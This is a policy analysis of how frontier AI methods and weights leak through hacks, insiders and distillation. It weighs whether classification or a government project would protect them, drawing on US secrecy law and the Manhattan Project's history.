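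One way to estimate the value of better methods is by the computing power they save. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance. If a developer's methods are *m* months ahead, a rival needs about 2<sup>*m*/8</sup> times as much computing power to match it. That is 2.8 times as much for a one-year lead and 8 times as much for a two-year lead. For a country short of advanced chips, stealing a year's worth of insights would be like nearly tripling its supply.

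The study also gives a more recent estimate of about threefold a year, almost the same pace, and cites *The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. That paper covers the falling cost of running models, so it only indirectly supports the older figure for training.

Neither estimate shows what a single theft would yield. The older one is an average for a whole field over years when researchers published many of the largest advances, including the transformer and RLHF. A thief might get one useful technique without the others it depends on. A rival that stole everything would catch up only to where the leader stood on the day of the theft.

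The study cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example of methods making up for scarce hardware. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The comparison favors DeepSeek because its figure of US$5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3. Analysts put its total hardware spending at well over US$500 million. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that the apparent efficiency came from harvesting the outputs of American models as well as from engineering.

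### What outsiders and insiders have taken

The 2023 breach of OpenAI shows how methods can leak while weights stay safe. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), reprinting a New York Times report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. According to Fortune (2024), the company told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, and it did not think the hacker had links to a foreign government. The breach prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, to warn the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets.

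The best-documented insider case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then set up his own. He pitched investors on a supercomputer adapted from Google's designs. He copied the files onto his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

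In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly US$190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US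 sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The Ding case is good evidence that one employee with ordinary access can remove a large amount of technical knowledge over many months. The prosecution did not prove that Ding meant to help a state, so the case is poor evidence of what a state can gain this way. The theft required no unusual spying techniques. ISL3 calls for software that monitors for such copying, and a well-known company can install it as easily as a secret laboratory.

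Distillation requires access only to a model's answers, not to its developer's documents or staff. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

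The dispute is partly about where legitimate imitation ends. Anthropic calls distillation a common and legitimate technique, which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that the three companies broke its terms of service and got around its ban on use from certain regions. The American government has sided with the American developers. Besides the security agencies' warning in September, the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

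A company that distills a rival's model learns to reproduce the model's behavior but doesn't necessarily learn how the rival trained it. The rival can therefore lose much of the advantage its training method gave it, even if the method stays secret. Restricting access to the model's outputs is the only sure protection. A government program with no outside customers would have that protection even if everyone knew the program existed.

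### Does protecting know-how require a closed program?

The case for secrecy is stronger for insights than for weights. If know-how travels in people's heads, protecting it means controlling where those people go, whom they talk to and perhaps which job they take next. ISL5 goes far toward this kind of control, with cleared staff who live on site, cannot travel freely and do not know what their colleagues are doing. Such a workplace looks much like Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's secret laboratory. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how scientists there could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues.

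Sella Nevo, a co-author of both RAND studies, told AI Frontiers that the comparison exaggerates what SL5 requires. He said most work in an AI laboratory does not involve reading the best model's full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. This is a good answer for weights but a less convincing one for insights, because researchers cannot improve a training method without knowing what it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect protecting insights to restrict daily work more broadly than protecting weights does. Compartments can reduce the number of people under the strictest rules, but only if the developer can divide its research without crippling it.

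A program facing top-priority state espionage probably has to be closed to outsiders, but it can be closed without hiding its existence. None of the measures that the RAND study adds at any level requires a developer to conceal that it is working on frontier AI. Some would make concealment harder, because other researchers would notice if well-known colleagues stopped publishing and traveling. An acknowledged program can explain such absences without revealing what those researchers are working on.

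Keeping staff names secret is more useful. A spy who wants to get information from a researcher in conversation has to know whom to approach, which is one reason ISL5 hides the members of a compartment even from their colleagues. An acknowledged program can withhold these names, just as it can withhold the names of people with access to the weights.

### How long a secret method lasts

A developer can stop every leak and still lose its advantage, because rivals may discover the same method themselves or find a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may remain uniquely valuable for years. They do not measure how common each kind is, so readers cannot estimate from their study how much secrecy would help.

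A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose rivals would take an average of *a* years to discover a method on their own, and the method would take an average of *b* years to leak. If the two events are independent and each has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, the secret lasts *ab*/(*a* + *b*) years on average. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Average time until rivals discover it | Average time until it leaks | Average life of the secret | Average life if nothing leaks |
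|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 6 months | 1 year |
| 1 year | 4 years | 9.6 months | 1 year |
| 5 years | 1 year | 10 months | 5 years |

Perfect security adds less than three months when rivals are close behind and security is already decent, as in the second row, but more than four years when rivals would take years to find the method. The strictest rules therefore make sense for a few unusual insights, but much less sense for the many improvements that several laboratories are likely to reach at about the same time. However, a developer may not know which kind it has, because it cannot see its rivals' unpublished work.

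Advocates of secrecy can reply that a program protects a continuous stream of insights. Each may lose its value within a year, but if none leaks early, the program could consistently stay several months further ahead. At the historical pace of algorithmic progress, six extra months are equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much computing power. A program would have to weigh this substantial advantage against the research it loses by keeping its own scientists apart. If separating them slows discovery by more than the leaks would have helped rivals, the program ends up with a smaller lead.

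Releasing a product also gives away information, even when nobody distills it. Outsiders may infer part of a model's design from its answers, speed and benchmark results. More importantly, they learn what is possible and can stop spending money on approaches that had looked equally promising. The RAND study's example of an easily noticed insight is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 four months later. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled o1 to build R1, so DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method independently.

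A government program that releases no product avoids giving rivals these clues. But it cannot stop companies from giving them, and as long as companies sell models of similar ability, rivals can learn much of what is possible from those models.

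## What classification adds to security and what it costs

Companies that sell frontier models show rivals what is possible, however well a government laboratory protects its own work. A government could respond by bringing the companies' research under official secrecy too. Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series he published soon after leaving OpenAI. He presents it mainly as a forecast that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but he also thinks it should have one, and that security is almost a sufficient reason by itself.

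### The argument for a government project

Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and then make progress so fast that a lead of a few months could decide a war. He most fears a theft just before that point. A rival that stole the weights of an automated researcher could run many copies and have them build the next model, even if its own scientists had been far behind. Training methods need protection years earlier, because laboratories are already inventing the methods that later models will use.

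*Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay, estimates that American methods are worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. At his assumed rate of progress, half an order of magnitude a year, that is a lead of two to four years. That looks optimistic, given that DeepSeek released its reasoning model four months after OpenAI's.

He concedes that companies could do much better on their own. Wall Street trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and AI companies could copy their precautions. This might stop ordinary industrial spying, but he doubts it would stop China's intelligence services if AI became their top priority. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China would probably still get the weights even if a company ran a crash security program. The expert thought only something close to a government project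 could bring the probability of theft below 10 percent. That estimate is one person's guess, and RAND's experts were divided on the question.

Aschenbrenner argues that the government has an advantage in security because it has powers companies lack. It can investigate employees thoroughly, threaten leakers with prison, defend data centers with force and draw on what the National Security Agency (NSA) knows about foreign hackers. It can also solve the problem that a company accepting a 10 percent slowdown for security may lose to a less careful competitor, even though the country is better off if every company accepts it. He would rather have the United States advance at 90 percent speed and keep its discoveries than advance at full speed and lose them all.

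In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) reached a similar conclusion after a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists. They toured a US$2 billion data center with former special forces soldiers, one of whom described an attack costing less than US$20,000 that could destroy a key component. The site's security chief said repairs would take at least six months.

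Sabotage of this kind also makes theft easier. If a developer in a race loses its best-protected site, it must either stop work or move to a less secure one, where spies have a better chance of reaching the weights.

Many of the people Harris and Harris interviewed are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they said. The study's claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory rests largely on the judgment of former officials. A former OpenAI researcher was more specific, describing one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said the company knew about both and left them unfixed for months.

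Neither Aschenbrenner nor Harris and Harris argue for a program whose existence is secret. Aschenbrenner expects companies to join a national venture more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He advises against keeping the program from Congress, as happened with the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. But his model for an alliance with other democracies is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact between Britain and the United States. Harris and Harris want public oversight, partly because they think a credible claim to democratic control would help the United States exploit divisions in Beijing.

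The forecast had not come true by May 2026. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found no merger of laboratories, no trillions in funding from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project. He calls this finding provisional because some deadlines fall in 2028 or later.

### What the government may classify

The main classification rules are in Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They still apply. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification from within the National Archives, named the order as their source in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

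An official can classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons, the capabilities of systems and projects, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The classification level is Confidential if disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

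The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security, or any information if they significantly doubt that it needs classifying. Under these rules, classifying model weights is easier to justify than classifying training methods. An official could easily describe the damage if a rival obtained a model that can attack power grids. A method that makes every language model cheaper to train, including those that write advertisements, is closer to basic research.

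The order also treats a program's existence and its contents as separate information. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and should put the secret parts in an addendum where practicable. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June directive on AI for national security, follows this pattern. The memorandum is public and announces a classified annex to follow within 90 days. By the same logic, an official who wants to hide an AI program's existence must be able to describe the damage that revealing its existence alone would cause.

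Nobody can go to court to enforce the rule about doubtful cases, so it is a weak safeguard. Lauren Harper, in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), calls overclassification rampant and says administrations of both parties have exploited it. According to ISOO, the panel that hears final appeals has more than 1,200 cases waiting, and over half of them exist because an agency missed a deadline.

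Classification also lasts a long time by the standards of AI. Officials can choose an early date or event for declassification, but if they cannot identify one, the default is 10 years, which they can extend to 25. A leak does not end classification. If somebody posted a classified model online, its weights could remain classified, and cleared employees would have to treat the file as secret even though anyone could download it.

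Nuclear weapons information falls under a stricter law. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created the category of Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if no official has classified it and the government does not own it. This principle is known as "born secret".

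In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule can constitutionally bind private citizens who work from public sources.

Borrowing from these rules for AI, as Harrigan proposes considering, would therefore be a bigger step than it sounds. An AI version of Restricted Data would drop the requirement that the government own the information, so it could cover a training method that a graduate student invented at home. It would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

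### Which protections depend on hiding the program

Under the order, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. This eligibility is usually called a security clearance. Its advantage over a company's own vetting does not depend on keeping the employer secret.

Secure facilities work just as well when the public knows about them. The SL5 Standard's Red Zones draw on the rules for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities, the government's own secure facilities. Harris and Harris want new data centers built far from cities, partly because local planning records and freedom of information requests could reveal security-sensitive details. A government could solve that problem by classifying the floor plans and the list of suppliers.

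Compartments protect information by keeping it from colleagues, so they work about as well when the public knows the program exists. Aschenbrenner estimates that thousands of people across the laboratories can see the most important secrets, while only dozens at a given laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough. Restrictions on travel and outside contacts don't require a hidden program either. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek, one of the most famous AI companies in the world, made certain employees hand in their passports, that local officials told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and that a provincial Communist Party committee screened its potential investors.

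Criminal law also applies to both public and hidden programs. No single American statute punishes every leak of classified information, and employees of private companies already face prison for stealing trade secrets.

| Law | What it punishes | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, main provision | Unauthorized sharing or keeping of national defense information | 10 years |
| Espionage Act, aid to foreign governments | Giving such information to a foreign government with intent to harm the United States or help that government | Life, or death in some cases |
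| Atomic Energy Act | Sharing Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States or help another country | Life |
| Economic Espionage Act | Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| Economic Espionage Act, ordinary theft | Stealing trade secrets for anyone else's economic benefit | 10 years |

Classification mainly changes what prosecutors have to prove. Linwei Ding's espionage convictions failed on intent. If Google's chip designs had been national defense information, prosecutors could have charged him with willfully keeping documents he had no right to keep, without proving that he meant to help a foreign government. Classification would make some insiders easier to punish, whether or not the public knew about the program they worked for.

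Offensive operations are the hardest protection to combine with openness. Harris and Harris insist that defenses alone will not hold, and that a national project must disrupt rival programs from its first day. These operations have to stay secret, but the laboratory does not, because intelligence agencies can run them separately. They still make the laboratory's openness less reassuring, since a rival would have reason to doubt the peaceful intentions of a country that had just sabotaged its data center.

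### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived programs

The order allows special access programs for secrets that need more protection than an ordinary clearance provides. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six senior officials or their principal deputies can create one. The six include the secretaries of defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. Unless a law requires the program, the official must find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal rules for access are not enough. Officials must keep the number of these programs to an "absolute minimum", limit each one to a reasonably small group of people and review it every year.

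The Pentagon often describes the purpose of an acknowledged program and usually publishes its budget. It hides the existence, purpose and budget of an unacknowledged program. Contractors may have to disguise purchases, and employees can't tell their families what they work on. A waived program is an unacknowledged program with reduced reporting to Congress.

Federal law sets a minimum for that reporting. The Pentagon must normally give the congressional defense committees an annual report on its special access programs and notify them 30 days before starting a new one. The secretary of defense can waive this requirement for sensitive information, but must then give that information to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. So even when the secretary uses the waiver, a few members of Congress know about the program, which was not true of the early Manhattan Project.

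Moving an AI program from acknowledged to unacknowledged status would add cover stories and a hidden budget, but it would not improve physical security or make vetting stricter. Harris and Harris note that the largest cloud companies expected to spend about US$300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending, and expect a secure national project to cost significantly more each year. Spending on that scale would be very hard to hide in a classified budget line. Unacknowledged status is more realistic for smaller efforts, such as a team that adapts an existing model for a cyberweapon.

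### How privately made weights could come under control

The government can classify only what it owns or controls, which is a serious obstacle in AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that national security agencies depend on AI infrastructure they do not own, and that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate". Officials cannot classify a company's model merely because it is dangerous, but they have several indirect ways to do so.

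The simplest way to bring a model under classification is a contract. If an agency pays a company to build a model, an official can classify it because the company produces it for the government. A contractor who creates something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Buying access to an existing commercial model does not let an official classify it. NSPM-11 also relies on contracts, but it tells agencies to use them to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system on which troops depend. This gives the government control over how a system behaves without making its weights secret.

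Training on classified data is a second way that model weights can become classified. Anyone who reproduces or summarizes classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. A language model can sometimes repeat passages from its training data, so an agency would have good reason to treat a model trained on secret reports as equally secret. The restriction would apply only to the new version of the weights, and the company could keep selling the original.

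Patent law offers a narrower route. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant not to disclose an invention if a defense agency believes publication would harm national security, even if the inventor never took government money. An order lasts up to a year and is renewable, and the penalty for breaking it is up to two years in prison. Inventors can seek compensation. But the law applies only to inventions that someone tries to patent, so an AI company can avoid it by keeping a training method as a trade secret. Companies also don't generally patent model weights.

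Export controls apply more widely, because the government does not have to own the technology. The Commerce Department can forbid a company to send a technology abroad without a license. It can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country, with exceptions that include permanent residents. If applied to training methods, this rule could stop a company from sharing its research with some of its staff.

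On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026 argues that such interventions amount to a licensing system in practice. The episode shows that an agency can take a privately made model off the market within days without classifying it. The public knew that the models existed and who had made them, so this was not an example of secrecy.

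### Government help without classification

Aschenbrenner's list of things that only a government can provide mixes two kinds of power. The power to imprison people for leaking defense secrets depends on the nature of the information. Threat warnings, security testing and guards are services that an agency can offer even to a company whose work remains unclassified.

NSPM-11 takes this second approach. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which experts attack AI systems to find weaknesses, help with vetting staff, and better protection for data centers. Agencies can also support security research that companies could not do alone. The provision does not require participating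 companies to classify their models.

Existing classification can even hinder this help. Harris and Harris report that frontier laboratories do not know the full range of threats against them, and recommend that the government declassify useful warnings quickly. The standards for shielding computers against stray radio signals are also classified. A company needs some cleared employees and a secure room to read such material, but the rest of its staff can work as before.

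Unclassified cooperation is not always public, though. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had agreements to examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. An executive order of June 2, 2026 has since given the NSA a role in judging frontier models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A government can therefore learn a lot about private AI without the public learning much, even when nothing is classified.

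### What secrecy did to wartime invention

The best evidence on the drawbacks of official secrecy comes from the Second World War, when the American patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. The orders halted the applications and barred inventors from disclosing their work or filing abroad. They were most common in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

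The economist Daniel Gross used this episode as a natural experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). He compared inventions and fields affected by the orders with unaffected ones, and followed later patents to see what inventors built on. The orders appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. They also made it harder to bring inventions to market and reduced later work based on them. Firms moved their patenting away from fields in which they had received orders, and did so until at least 1960.

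Gross could not assign secrecy at random. Officials kept secret the inventions that seemed most useful to an enemy, and these may have differed from the rest in other ways. The end of the war also changed demand for military technology. Still, the size of the program and the length of the record make Gross's study much better evidence than anecdotes about particular laboratories.

The result does not directly apply to frontier AI. Wartime secrecy orders hid inventions that patents would otherwise have published, whereas leading AI companies had largely stopped publishing their advances by 2024, as Aschenbrenner points out. Classifying methods that are already secret takes less away from outside inventors. Most of the new loss would fall on the companies' own employees, who could no longer share findings with colleagues or freely use what they had learned in a later job. Safety researchers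 would also be affected. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop states would greatly slow both safety research and research on new capabilities. Outside experts could also lose the chance to review safety work.

The wartime effect on commerce may be the more relevant one. Private investors have paid for most frontier AI and expect a return, which a classified model with no customers would not provide. Harris and Harris suggest letting investors share the profits from any models the project can sell securely, but every such sale would make distillation possible again.

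### Recruiting researchers who can get a clearance

Researchers need a clearance before they can start classified work. In late 2024 the average wait for a Top Secret clearance was around eight months, even counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. In 2004 Congress had set a target of 60 days for most clearances. Better algorithms have historically halved the computing power a model needs about every eight months. Some people can start sooner on an interim clearance, but an agency may hesitate to grant one for its most valuable secrets.

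Harris and Harris heard from several security professionals that the vetting process is also less thorough than it should be, because investigators ignore useful commercial and public information. They think private background checks could be both faster and better, and suggest an executive order that would let the government recognize them. This recommendation somewhat weakens the case for a government project, since vetting is supposed to be one of the things only the government does well.

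Citizenship is a harder problem, because clearances are generally open only to American citizens and many leading AI researchers are not citizens. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of research staff at the frontier laboratories were born abroad, and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. This is one person's impression, and some of those born abroad will have become citizens.

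Better data on a slightly different group support the same conclusion. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top-ranked researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States.

The government can give a foreign citizen with rare skills a Limited Access Authorization, and Harris and Harris want to expand this program aggressively. Under the rules for contractors, however, the authorization does not cover Top Secret information or Restricted Data. If officials classified the best models as Top Secret, a large share of the people who know how to improve them could not work on them unless the rules changed.

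Harris and Harris also want close scrutiny of anyone with relatives or assets in China, including American citizens, because Chinese intelligence pressures such people. They acknowledge that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American technology. A project that turned them away would lose their skills, and some might take those skills to a rival.

Classification may also deter researchers who could get clearance. Harris and Harris expect constant monitoring, including inspections of phones and laptops, and admit that such measures "slow down research and frustrate researchers". Aschenbrenner adds that researchers would have less freedom to leave. Those who do leave may not take classified information with them, and their nondisclosure agreements still apply. A researcher might therefore be unable to use their own best idea at their next employer, which is a strong reason to join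 a private company instead, if any are still allowed to compete.

Hiding the program's existence would make recruitment even harder, because the program could not advertise, visit universities or appeal to patriotism as an acknowledged one can. It would have to approach candidates individually without telling them much, and each person who declined would still know that somebody was hiring.

### Whether a temporary lead is worth the cost

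Aschenbrenner responds to these drawbacks by arguing that a short lead at the right moment may matter more than any later harm secrecy does to science. He argues that a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months to make its newest systems safer, whereas with a two-month lead it would have to keep racing even if those systems behaved strangely. On this view, slower invention ten years later matters little if the country gets through the next two years.

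The strength of this reply depends on how much secrecy slows research in those two years. Suppose a project starts six months ahead of its rival. Without strict security, leaks keep the rival only two months behind. With strict security, nothing leaks, but the project works more slowly while the rival advances on its own. The table uses illustrative numbers and gives the lead in months of progress at the project's unrestricted pace.

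| Slowdown from secrecy | Lead after two years if the rival works at 80 percent of the unrestricted pace | Lead after two years if the rival works at the full unrestricted pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 30 percent | 3.6 months | Rival ahead by 1.2 months |
| 50 percent | Rival ahead by 1.2 months | Rival ahead by 6 months |

At a 10 percent slowdown, secrecy beats the two-month lead in both columns. It stays worthwhile until the slowdown reaches about 37 percent against the slower rival and about 17 percent against the equally fast one. Aschenbrenner's 10 percent is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the slowdown at a classified AI laboratory. He argues that starting early would reduce it, because a project loses less time if it tightens security gradually than if it has to do so all at once in a crisis.

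The table also compares strict secrecy only with a laboratory that leaks almost everything. A company with government help, good vetting and a few tightly held secrets would fall in between, and might give up much less speed. To justify its drawbacks, classification has to improve on that company's security, not just on the weak security that Aschenbrenner saw in 2024.

A government can plan for secrecy to end. The order allows officials to tie declassification to an event, such as the release of a more advanced model, and the wartime patent office lifted its secrecy orders within months of the war's end. But those secrecy orders had lasting effects. Fifteen years after the war, the firms that had received them were still patenting less in the affected fields.

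## How publicly known government programs have kept technical secrets

The United States has publicly acknowledged several programs while keeping their technical details secret. Its nuclear weapons and spy satellite programs have long enough histories to show how well this works. The atomic bomb is the most useful case because the government hid the whole program until August 1945, then had to protect many of the same secrets after the program became public. The record is biased because nobody can count programs that have stayed completely hidden as successes for secrecy.

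### The bomb project before Hiroshima

The Manhattan Project had remote sites, guarded gates and strict compartmentalization, and its existence was secret, but the Soviet Union learned of the Allied work almost at the start. In 1941 British scientists reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. Their report reached Moscow that October, the same month President Franklin Roosevelt's science adviser briefed him on it, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap and at first did nothing with the report.

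The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to America with a British scientific team. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by congressional staff, the British vouched for him and the Americans accepted their word without further inquiry. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the kind of uranium used in bombs, and was one of three Britons with complete access to that work. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he helped make the first bombs and heard early ideas about the hydrogen bomb. He sent the Soviet Union extensive written data on the separation process and the weapons.

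David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of molds for the bomb's explosive lenses. His testimony suggests that he learned far more than his job required, despite compartmentalization. He also gave his courier a list of colleagues who might agree to spy.

The committee estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two other scientists had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. This estimate was a judgment rather than a calculation, and it left out Theodore Hall, a physicist who joined Los Alamos at 18 and gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. American codebreakers later identified him in Soviet messages, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned of his role only in the 1990s. Because Hall and Fuchs both worked at the laboratory, Soviet scientists could check one account against the other.

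Hiding the program may have worked better against Germany. According to Holloway, the British report never reached German scientists. Their leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was interned in England when he heard about Hiroshima, and at first he did not believe it. But Germany had other reasons for failing to build a bomb, including a divided scientific community and perhaps Heisenberg's lack of effort. Hiding a program can help keep its secrets from an enemy with no spies inside, but it did little against one whose agents already worked there.

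The committee knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States between mid-1946 and its report in April 1951, although the program's existence was public throughout that period. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the committee could count only spies who had been caught. Security had also changed in other ways, as the wartime alliance with Moscow was over and the FBI was investigating people before they received access.

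### Drawing a line in the Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the Manhattan Project's most important secret, that an atomic bomb worked. Nagasaki revealed that a bomb could also be made with plutonium instead of uranium. On August 11, 1945, two days after Nagasaki, the government released a general account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth.

Some officials wanted the report so that citizens could understand how the bomb would affect world politics. Smyth recalled in an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency that those in charge of secrecy wanted it too, because they thought complete secrecy was impossible when so many people had taken part and the discoveries were so spectacular. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, adds that they expected a selective release to make the most sensitive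 secrets easier to keep. An official account would show everyone who had worked on the project what they could disclose.

Smyth and another physicist, Richard Tolman, wrote rules for what to include. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, sets out three groups of conditions:

- The information was important for understanding the project, or was of real scientific interest and useful to American scientists.
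- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from existing knowledge once they knew that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year.

Quist says that an item had to satisfy one condition in each group, but the wording he reproduces joins the last two groups with "or", which would be a looser test. The rules excluded anything on how to construct a bomb. Because the explosions had already revealed some information, the rules let the authors publish whatever a good scientist could by then deduce.

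That November Tolman led a committee of seven scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, that drew up a longer-term policy. The committee thought close control of much scientific information could make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country "disastrously" over about twenty years. They sorted the project's subjects into those to release at once, those to consider releasing and those to keep secret. They advised against circulating the complete guide, because a full list of what was secret would give an overall picture of the project.

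The policy led to a fairly fast release of scientific papers. About 500 documents were public by the end of 1946. In 1947, reviewers examined about 1,200 more and recommended releasing over 1,000 of them. The government could therefore give scientists much of what they wanted without publishing a bomb design.

### How much the report helped Soviet scientists

People who had worked on the Manhattan Project disagreed about the report from the beginning. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to protect the details but was willing to reveal which ways of making bomb material had worked and roughly how, because he thought newspapers would soon work that out. His critics thought the general route was the more important secret, because a country that knew it would find the details for itself, while one that did not might spend years on a method that could never succeed.

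The Soviet Union certainly read the report closely. The first edition, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence about an unforeseen effect that nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working. By-products of the reaction were absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. Someone removed the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September 1945, so anyone who compared the two editions could see that the Americans regretted including it. The Russian translation followed the Princeton edition but restored the sentence word for word. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that Soviet readers had studied the report in great detail.

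According to the Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee newspaper, the Princeton historian Michael Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that American publications did not reveal enough to build a bomb but gave a highly organized state a general blueprint.

The Soviet Union learned much less from the Smyth Report than a country with no spies in the project would have. Klaus Fuchs had described the gaseous diffusion process, which proved far superior to the other ways of separating uranium, and had supplied numbers that the report left out. The report's main added value to Soviet managers was probably that they could give it to thousands of engineers, whereas they could show a spy's documents only to a few trusted people. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn even read a copy in a labor camp.

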